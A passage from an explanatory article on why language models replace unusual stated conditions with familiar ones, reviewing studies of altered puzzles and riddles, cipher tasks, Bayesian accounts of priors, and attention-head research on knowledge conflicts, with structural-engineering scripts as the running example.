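OpenAI's o1 solved 87% of the original puzzles and 60% of the altered versions. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%. The altered versions were easier, so difficulty cannot explain the drop, but perhaps the models were bad at easy problems of this sort for some other reason. To check, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the altered puzzles to a new setting with the same logic. In one puzzle, for example, chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

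| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Same logic as the altered puzzle, new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison solved the easy problem more often in the new setting, where it did not look like the famous one. The improvements ranged from 5 to 19 percentage points. For o3 the difference is only about three puzzles out of 64, which is weak evidence by itself, but the consistency across models is more convincing.

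The written solutions support the same conclusion. Malek and colleagues found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original one in 31 cases, and o1 did so in 22. Recalled material did not always lead to a wrong answer, so a test that checked only answers would miss some cases. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by repeating the original argument about remainders and finding no contradiction. It did not identify the simpler solution, which was to pair up the purple and yellow chameleons.

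*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, mid-2026) reports a similar test with 30 riddles and newer models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days later, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered each version ten times. They were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

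The 100 people who took the same test showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, which confirms that the altered versions are easier. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the result doesn't show that people are immune to the trap. Someone who already knows the cowboy riddle might well answer "the horse" before hearing how the altered version ends.

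To link the errors to memory more directly, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall went with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of solving the altered riddle. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the memorized answer were displacing the one the altered riddle called for.

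Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is reasonable when a question has the form of a riddle. It is a reasonable first guess, as fixed supports arguably are for a building frame. But in both cases the prompt then includes a detail that should decide the question, and the model gives it too little weight.

### Conditions that the model explains away

The models in these tests may have overlooked the change, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), contains examples in which the model clearly read the unusual condition and then rejected it. One prompt included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs.

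Another example alters the well-known problem in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci numbers. Jang and colleagues made the pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. The model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and returned to the Fibonacci numbers. These examples are substitutions in the strict sense because the prompt stated the condition and the model replaced it with the usual one. They are also easier to catch than a wrong digit in a support line, at least for a user who can see the reasoning.

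Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 85.5% of the original problems from one maths collection and 30.6% of the altered ones. However, the altered problems came from a language model, and although another model and a person checked them, some of the official answers are wrong. One problem asks for the real numbers x that satisfy

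(x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2

and the official answer is 3 or −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3, and a model that gave it would have lost the mark. For another problem the official minimum is 1/36, although 1/84 is possible. These are two of the six maths problems that the paper prints. If the rest of the set is similar, part of the drop from 85.5% to 30.6% has nothing to do with familiarity. The puzzles are simpler to check, for example a car park that is only partly full and a driver who needs a space, but there is no comparison score for their originals.

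Other tests have found the same kind of error in altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The models were nearly perfect on the classics but often gave the stock solution to the variations. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. In the altered version the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching.

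There is also evidence that unfamiliar wording alone does little damage. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on puzzles about what people know about each other's knowledge, such as the one in which children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. It kept the logic but replaced the story, for instance with a safety inspection, and most models still did well. They struggled when the puzzle became harder, with an asymmetric setup and several steps of reasoning.

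This fits the results of Malek and colleagues, who found that a new setting helped. Models handle a new story fairly well, whether it keeps the old solution or has a new, easy one. They have trouble when the prompt looks like a well-known problem but contains a condition that changes the answer. An ordinary building frame with one unusual support has this form. It is unknown whether the effect is as large there, since few building frames are as famous as the Monty Hall problem.

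### Conditions that the prompt only implies

Some widely discussed failures involve a condition that is not stated in the prompt. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 short questions in 20 categories. In one question, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The reader has to infer that the car must come along.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 39.7%. On questions like the one about the rental car, the eight models averaged 40%. Tang attributes this to a learned rule of thumb that if a place is close, walking is usually the right advice. A model that recommends walking has failed to draw an inference but has not contradicted anything in the prompt, so this is not a substitution as defined here, although it resembles the pull towards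 a common structure. Other categories are closer to substitution. For example, when a user mentions that the internet connection is down and asks whether to search online for a solution or phone the provider, the decisive fact is in the prompt. The models averaged 60.8% in that category.

BrainBench has no matched questions in which the short walk would be the right choice, so a model that always recommended driving would get full marks on the rental car question without understanding it. The frame tests have the same weakness because they use fixed supports throughout.

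Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much this distorts the scores. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. The edit removes the hidden condition and reverses the sensible answer. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of answers where the condition applied, but also in 31% of those where it didn't. The figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 96% and 10% for the human raters who checked the questions. All ten models scored higher on the one-sided test than on the pairs. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 99% and 12%, distinguished the two situations about as well as the human raters.

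In the same study, seven open models had to choose between walking and driving to a car wash at distances from 10 m to 100 km. Li and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model. All seven became more likely to choose driving as the distance grew, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance would have made no difference to a model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car. This need multiplied the odds of driving by a factor that was roughly constant within each model, but ranged from about 7 in one to about 24,000 in another. In six of the seven, the increase was too small to make driving the more likely answer when the car wash was 100 m away.

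This resembles the earlier arithmetic with pinned and fixed supports, in which a word in the prompt multiplied the odds set by the prior. The car wash results suggest that real models can combine a learned preference and a condition in a similar way, at least when the condition is implied. A plainly stated condition might affect the answer much more, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two cases in this experiment.

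In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected requests on which a strong model had already failed, so this rate is weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use.

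### Do newer models still do it?

Newer models did not always do better on the altered riddles. Google's improved from 48.3% correct with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 91.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, only a few points below the newer model's score on the original riddles. OpenAI's did not improve, scoring 46.6% with GPT-4.1 and 43.5% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model on the original riddles, 98.8%, and the worst on the altered ones, 30.1%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.6% of the altered ones right. Fascendini and colleagues report that they ran all nine models without an extended reasoning mode and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little opportunity to correct a mistaken first answer.

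Newer models scored higher on tests of implied conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% on BrainBench, 31 points more than GPT-4o. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% to 45.5% between versions 5.4 and 5.5.

All of these models are older than GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Yang and Wang tested on design briefs. Scores jumped between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates for 2025 models, including the 27 and 20 reversions in the process experiment, are poor estimates for a model released in late 2026.

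## Why does training favour the common version?

In pretraining, a model learns both how often each kind of text occurs and which wording tends to go with it. The earlier example, with 19 fixed supports for every pinned one, combined the two. Whether the model writes the right support depends on which of them has more influence on its output.

### The arithmetic of priors and wording

A model trained to predict text learns P(output | prompt), the probability of an output given a prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, splits this into two factors:

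P(output | prompt) ∝ P(output) × P(prompt | output)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(output) is the training prior. P(prompt | output) is the likelihood, or how probable this prompt would be if that output were the right answer to it. For a choice between an unusual version U and a common version C, the formula becomes a statement about odds:

P(U | prompt) / P(C | prompt) = P(U) / P(C) × P(prompt | U) / P(prompt | C)

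The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the wording favours the unusual version.

The beam from Liu and colleagues has nothing under its right half. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a layout with a support under each end starts out 99 times more likely than one with a free end.

| Strength of the wording in favour of the free end | Resulting odds | Probability of the free end |
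| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 50 to 1 | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

These rates apply to random draws. If the software always takes the most probable token, and the layout depends on a single token, the model never leaves the end free at 50 to 1 and always leaves it free at 1,000 to 1.

The table also shows that the explanation is incomplete. Hardly any engineer who wants a support under each end would write that the right half has none. A clear statement should therefore count as evidence of far more than 50 to 1, and a prior of 99 to 1 should not matter much. A substitution is likely only if the model also underrates the wording as evidence.

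Training gives it some reason to. The penalty in pretraining is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If two versions are equally common, a model that knows their frequencies but ignores the wording pays 0.69 on average for each choice. If one version makes up 99% of cases, the same model pays only 0.056. Learning to read the wording perfectly would save about 12 times less in the lopsided case, so there is much less pressure to learn it. (This exaggerates the problem for a word like "pinned", which also occurs in textbooks and in other kinds of code.)

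Small error rates also add up when a script repeats a choice. If a model gets each of 20 supports right with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to work out how long a task can get before the success rate drops below a given level. At 0.98 per support, more than half of scripts with 35 or more supports would contain an error.

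Independence is a poor assumption, though. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and found that models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Dependence could also help in a list of supports. If a model copies its first support line for all the others, it will get either all 20 right or all 20 wrong, so if the first line is right 98% of the time, the whole script will be too.

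### Evidence from ciphers and word games

Much of this account comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). *Embers of Autoregression* argues that a system trained to predict internet text should do worse on rare tasks, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. In principle, the prior probability of an answer is irrelevant in such a task because the prompt determines the answer. But a model's estimate of the likelihood is never perfect, so several answers stay possible, and the prior helps to decide between them.

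They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly with shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than other shifts. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the drop at 2, because the model could decode most messages with shifts of 1 and 3.

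GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

However, a low score on a rare task may only reflect little training on that task. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which gives 490.2. It answered 457.6. The familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) would have given 622.4, so this was a failed calculation with no sign of substitution.

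The experiments on improbable answers are closer to the engineering problem. With the shift held at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In one message, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". It also counted a row of 29 letters as 30, a number that occurs much more often in text. In a test with Pig Latin, a children's code, the prompt specified the ending "-yay" for words that begin with a vowel, but GPT-4 wrote "inay", "ofay" and "artay", using the more common "-ay". This is a substitution in the strict sense, since the prompt had stated the ending. However, rarer endings did not always lead to more substitutions. In the published examples with "-hay" and "-say", GPT-4 used the requested ending on two of the three words.

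Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the influences. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time before writing the whole word, and varied how probable the word was, how common the shift was and how many places the model had to count. All three affected accuracy. Accuracy fell as the count got longer, but jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting and is also the most common.

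Their comparison of the letters with the final word shows the effect of the prior. For nonsense words with a shift of 4, GPT-4 got all the letters right in 21 of 100 cases but then wrote a different word in 14 of those 21, as if it had worked out S, T, A, Z and then written "STAY". The right answer was already in its output, so neither a lack of skill nor a misread prompt can explain the change. The same tendency helped with real words. GPT-4 made a mistake in the letters in 74 of 100 cases but still produced the right word in 34 of those 74, compared with 1 of 79 for nonsense words.

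OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had less trouble with rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, report that it scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 3% for GPT-4. It did worse on rare tasks than on common ones only when the tasks were made harder, for example by having it sort words that all start with the same letter. But its accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was. On the shift cipher, it scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Training for reasoning therefore seems to have removed much of the difficulty with rare tasks but less of the bias towards likely text, at least in this 2024 model.

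### Measuring the prior itself

In the cipher experiments, researchers estimated how common something was from web text. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, instead inferred the prior from a model's own answers. They showed three small open models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters give no evidence for one shift over another, so any preference had to come from the model. All three had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar's cipher, the textbook example, uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely.

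Their method assumes that the prior and the evidence in the prompt add together when expressed as log odds. In the invented beam example, the prior contributes −ln 99 = −4.6 and wording worth 1,000 to 1 contributes +6.9. The sum is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 91%. But Cheng and colleagues used only prompts without evidence, so their experiments don't test this assumption.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers written as a character it would rarely adopt unprompted, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how probable an answer in character became. A formula that adds log prior odds to accumulated evidence predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. Behaviour changed little at first, then quickly around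 the point where prior and evidence balanced. Each further example counted for less than the one before, which a simple Bayesian calculation with independent examples would not predict.

A similar measurement would be easy in engineering. Prompts could ask for a frame without specifying its supports, and the model's choices would show its prior. If it wrote "fixed" in 99 of 100 scripts, its prior odds in favour of fixed supports would be roughly 99 to 1. This figure would apply only to that model and that kind of request, but it would replace guesses about what the training data contained.

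### Sentence patterns and human raters

When a request has one unusual condition, the model also draws on the rest of the prompt, most of which points to the ordinary version. Even the grammar can influence the answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained the open OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models still gave the trained answer about 90% of the time or more when the researchers swapped key words for their opposites, a change like turning "Where is Paris located?" into "Where is Paris undefined?". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 51% when the researchers instead used the sentence pattern of another subject area.

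Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, illustrates the finding with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model may still answer "France". That example is more extreme than the typical result. With random words in the right grammatical slots, the instruction-trained models gave the expected answer only 13–24% of the time. The link between pattern and subject was built into the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn such links rather than how strong they usually are. Shaib and colleagues saw similar drops in GPT-4o, but call that result speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained it on.

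An engineering prompt that resembles hundreds of ordinary frame problems may therefore push a language model towards an ordinary frame, even if the prompt specifies unusual supports. Nobody has measured this for structural models.

The later stages of training can also favour the common version. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the people whose ratings guide this training tend to prefer familiar text, and the model learns the preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which over 94% of calls returned the same option, although the prompts called for an even choice between several. For some prompts the preference exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale used above, or about a million to one. No wording in the table could overcome those odds. But these prompts gave the model no reason to prefer any option,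 and a stated condition might easily remove such a preference. Not every model narrows its output in this way, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some data, are more varied than they should be.

### Do models really apply Bayes' rule?

Models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as a by-product of learning to predict long documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model can predict it better by inferring what kind of document it is. Given a prompt with examples, the model infers in the same way what the examples have in common. On this view, a model asked for a frame infers which kind of engineering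 problem it has been given, and one unusual sentence may not be enough to change that inference.

The Bayesian view has several problems as a literal description of what models do. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence does not matter. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence changed the stated belief of four model versions more when it came first. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that order mattered even when the prompt told the models to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In addition, when a Bayesian learner extends a series of observations with its own predictions, its forecasts should not drift in one direction on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found such a drift in longer series.

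Some models barely update their beliefs on an unfamiliar task. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2 9B recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences it had to infer from earlier choices. Its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random picks would. After the model was trained on that assistant's recommendations, its own matched them 84% of the time.

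Defenders of the Bayesian view can treat these results as a matter of degree. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the distance between a real model and the ideal predictor the "Bayes gap", and derives limits on it that depend on how much the model has trained. McCoy and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a system trained on this problem should behave in some ways as if it computed a prior and a likelihood, whether or not it does. That is enough to explain substitutions, because the formula predicts the direction of the errors and that they become rarer as the wording gets clearer. It isn't reliable for exact rates. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) also points out that ordinary training fixes the balance between prior and evidence, and gives the user no direct way to turn the prior down.

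### Why the prior is worth having

A model without a prior would be nearly useless to an engineer. It could not infer that "fxied" means "fixed", or that a steel stiffness given as 200 probably means 200 GPa. It would have no basis for putting a frame's supports at the bottom if the prompt left out their position. People rely on such expectations too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter got the candle.

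Most people also ask for the usual version. With the invented frequencies from the beam example, a program that ignored the wording and always put a support under each end would be right on 99 of 100 requests. It would be wrong only for the one engineer who wanted something else. An engineer whose earlier scripts were all correct would have little reason to check the next one.

### Other explanations for the engineering errors

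The errors in structural models have at least three other possible causes, each of which would produce a different pattern of errors: the training data contained little code for the software, the language model reasons poorly about space, or the script is long.

| Explanation | Errors to expect | What should reduce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull towards the common version | "Fixed" for "pinned" much more often than the reverse | A setting in which pinned ends are the norm |
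| Little code for the software in training | Missing definitions and invented commands, with either kind of support | Documentation or a solved example in the prompt |
| Weak spatial reasoning | The right support on the wrong node; too many bays about as often as too few | A list of nodes with their coordinates |
| Long output | More errors towards the end of the script, with either kind of support | A shorter script with the same condition |

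A shortage of code in the training data could explain most of the failures in the frame tests by Geng and colleagues, where whole sets of scripts stopped with syntax errors. It does not explain why a model would add a support under a free end, since that requires writing a correct command where the prompt called for no support. Weak spatial reasoning accounts well for members that connect to the wrong node, but not for the processes that models put back into their usual order or the extra bosses on the television bracket.

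Length may have mattered for the larger frames. Sinha and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B had to keep a running total without reasoning first, it made almost no mistakes on the first step, but within 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. But a beam with two supports needs only a short script. Length is also a weaker explanation for models that reason before they answer. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and earlier mistakes did not make such models more error-prone.

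Scarce data is the explanation hardest to separate from the prior, because the same rarity causes both. If few training scripts contain pinned supports, the prior for them is low, and the model has also had little practice writing them. One test is to ask for only the line that pins node 1. If the model gets this line wrong, it doesn't know the command. If it gets the line right but writes a fixed support when the same condition is part of a full frame description, it knows the command but didn't use it.

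Comparing pinned with fixed supports would rule out poor spatial reasoning, and it could also test whether length explains the errors if it included a beam with two supports and a frame with 20. If length were the only problem, and each support were right with probability 0.98, both versions of the beam would be correct about 96% of the time and both versions of the frame about 67%. A pull towards fixed supports would lower the score for the pinned beam but not for the fixed one. Repeating the prompts without specifying the supports would measure the prior for each structure. Across models and kinds of structure, substitutions should then be more frequent where the prior is stronger.

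The strongest evidence would come from a case where the model's default is reversed. A model that learned about single beams from textbooks might write pinned supports when the prompt doesn't specify the supports. If it also changed stated fixed ends to pinned ones in beams, but changed pinned ends to fixed ones in building frames, then a missing command, poor spatial reasoning or the length of the script couldn't explain the reversal.

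## What happens inside the model when the prompt and the training disagree?

Bayes' rule predicts when a learned preference should outweigh a stated condition, but it doesn't identify the parts of a model that produce the result. Researchers look for those parts by creating knowledge conflicts, cases in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They mostly use small open models, because they need access to the internal numbers. They also prefer questions with one-word answers, so they can study the single step at which the model chooses the word.

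### Heads, layers and the running state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token, which serves as its running internal state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the work of layer l as

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where x is the state, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the feed-forward layer adds. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information from those tokens in proportion. A feed-forward layer works on one token's state at a time and seems to hold much of what the model learned in training. Only the attention heads can therefore carry the word "pinned" from the prompt to the place where the model is writing a support line.

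After the last layer, the model turns the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two scores is the log odds between those tokens. If the digit 0 scores 7 and the digit 1 scores 5, the odds favour 0 by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Since each layer only adds to the state, researchers can estimate how much each head or feed-forward layer contributed to that difference.

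Such an estimate doesn't show that a component caused the answer. To test that, researchers switch the component off, scale its output, or replace its output with one recorded while the model processed a different prompt. If this changes the answer, and doing the same to randomly chosen components doesn't, the component probably contributed to the original answer.

### A false sentence about a footballer

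In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three open models prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of" and checked which sport came next. The models had 3 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each was tested before and after instruction training. In the later layers, the researchers found "context heads", which raise the score of the answer stated in the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour the answer remembered from training.

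Before instruction training, Gemma gave the stated answer to 87% of the prompts. Suppressing its five strongest context heads lowered that rate by 83 percentage points. The drop was 41 points for Qwen and 31 for Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. Suppressing memory heads raised the rate by 4 to 25 points.

The percentages in the table show how often each model gave the stated answer. In the second version of the test, the prompt backed up the false claim with several invented details.

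| Model | One false sentence, before → after instruction training | False passage with details, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Instruction training made the models follow a single false sentence much less. Eight or nine of the ten most important attention heads were the same before and after, so the training seems to have changed how strongly existing heads act rather than which ones matter most.

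These results don't show that instruction training makes substitutions more likely. The prompts contained no instruction, and Pandere and colleagues left out the chat format used in instruction training. The stated answers were also false, so there was good reason to reject them. A specification can't be false in this way. When an engineer specifies that both ends of a beam are pinned, no real beam proves the statement wrong.

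### Where the approach came from

The search for such heads goes back to *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers gave Pythia-1.4b, an open research model, prompts that stated the wrong capital for a country and then asked for the capital. The model gave the stated city in 26% of 62,992 cases and the one learned in training in 43%. When the researchers multiplied the output of a single head by −0.7, which reversed its effect, those figures changed to 86.2% and 4%.

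Yu and colleagues also searched Pythia's training data. The more often a country appeared there, the more often the model gave the remembered capital, as the statistical account predicts. But the model repeated the city stated in the prompt less often when that city was common in the data. A simple preference for common words would have the opposite effect. Perhaps the model had learned more about common cities, including which countries they belong to, and this made it less likely to repeat the false statement.

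In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the conflict develops in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. First, information about the question reaches the last token. Attention heads in the middle and late layers then bring in the candidate answers, and the conflict arises when the model combines their contributions. Removing selected heads in eight models raised the average share of answers based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing other heads raised the share based on training from 49.7% to 93.7%.

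Ortu and colleagues found that a model can favour a remembered answer mainly by lowering the score of the answer in the prompt, rather than raising the score of the remembered one. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, the two attention heads that most favoured "Apple" mainly attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score. Multiplying these heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50%. So stronger attention to a stated condition can make a model less likely to follow it.

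They also found that models gave the remembered answer more often when the two answers had similar meanings. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered answer in almost 45% of cases. "Pinned" and "fixed" appear in similar sentences, so a model may represent them as similar too. If the effect carries over to specifications, a model would be more likely to substitute the wrong kind of support than something wildly inappropriate.

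### How general are these heads?

Attention heads that control the answer in one experiment often fail to do so in another. The head that determined which capital Pythia-1.4b gave mainly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change to the model and asked about other subjects, such as who makes a product, it gave both the stated and the remembered answers less often and gave more invalid answers.

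Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that even without the false sentence, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer above the false one on only 5,179 of 10,000 prompts, so nearly half of the prompts did not clearly set the prompt against a fact the model had learned. The main results still held on GPT-2 and Pythia after they removed these cases, but the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised.

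Rephrasing the end of the prompt as a question also markedly lowered the stated answer's score. This suggests that the models had partly been copying a repeated sentence, which they could do without treating it as a redefinition. The short prompts used by Pandere and colleagues also repeat the sentence, so copying may account for some of Gemma's 87%.

A head's role can change even within one kind of question. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same component can carry both information stated in the prompt and information remembered from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably. There may still be a more general mechanism, since *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that in many models a single direction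 in the internal state may govern whether the answer follows the prompt or prior knowledge.

### An instruction against the expected word

An explicit instruction resembles a specification more closely than a false statement about Messi does. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 short texts with one word, and told it not to use the word it would normally choose. A typical item asks for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Before adding the instruction, Rana measured how probable the forbidden word was.

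This method measures the prior and then tests whether it predicts the errors. The model used the word despite the instruction in 5% of samples when the word's starting probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. Errors clearly rose with the starting probability, but prompts with similar starting probabilities still differed widely, so a strong prior is far from a complete explanation.

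Rana then compared successes and failures among the prompts with the strongest expectations. On average, the instruction lowered the probability of the forbidden word by 90 percentage points in the successes and 19 in the failures. Some gap is unavoidable, since a failure by definition means that the word stayed probable. But the model's attention heads gave the instruction almost the same attention in both groups, so a lack of attention is unlikely to explain the failures.

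The failed and successful runs diverged in the last six of the 28 layers. In the final layer, the feed-forward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the attention heads subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. When Rana replaced the last layer's state in successful runs with the state from a run without the instruction, the forbidden word's probability rose by 38 points. The same replacement in the first 18 layers changed it by less than one point. The instruction's effect on the answer is therefore present in the late layers at the position where the model writes the word, though earlier layers may have prepared it at other positions.

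Ortu and colleagues found that attention heads mattered more than feed-forward layers, whereas here the feed-forward difference is larger. The tasks are too different for these results to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads can lose information from the prompt while the model writes, and that feed-forward layers can overwrite it with learned knowledge.

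The comparison with engineering is imperfect because Rana's instruction names the word to avoid, while a prompt that asks for pinned supports doesn't have to mention fixed ones. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more probable, possibly because it mentioned the word.

### Failing to read and failing to use

When an engineer asks for a pinned support and the model writes a fixed one, the model may have failed to read the condition, meaning that the word "pinned" never influenced the internal state from which the model writes the digit that sets the support. If the information was in that state but another influence decided the digit, the model failed to use it.

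When a model answers wrongly, researchers can use a probe to test whether its internal state still contains the value stated in the prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as that value, from the model's internal state. If it predicts the right value in cases where the model answered wrongly, the information was still present.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which a user changes a preference, for instance from a gluten-free meal to a Mediterranean one. The models sometimes answered with the old preference. In those cases, a probe that read the model's internal activations and chose among 21 possible values gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3.2–6.4%. The current value was only slightly harder to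 recover when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

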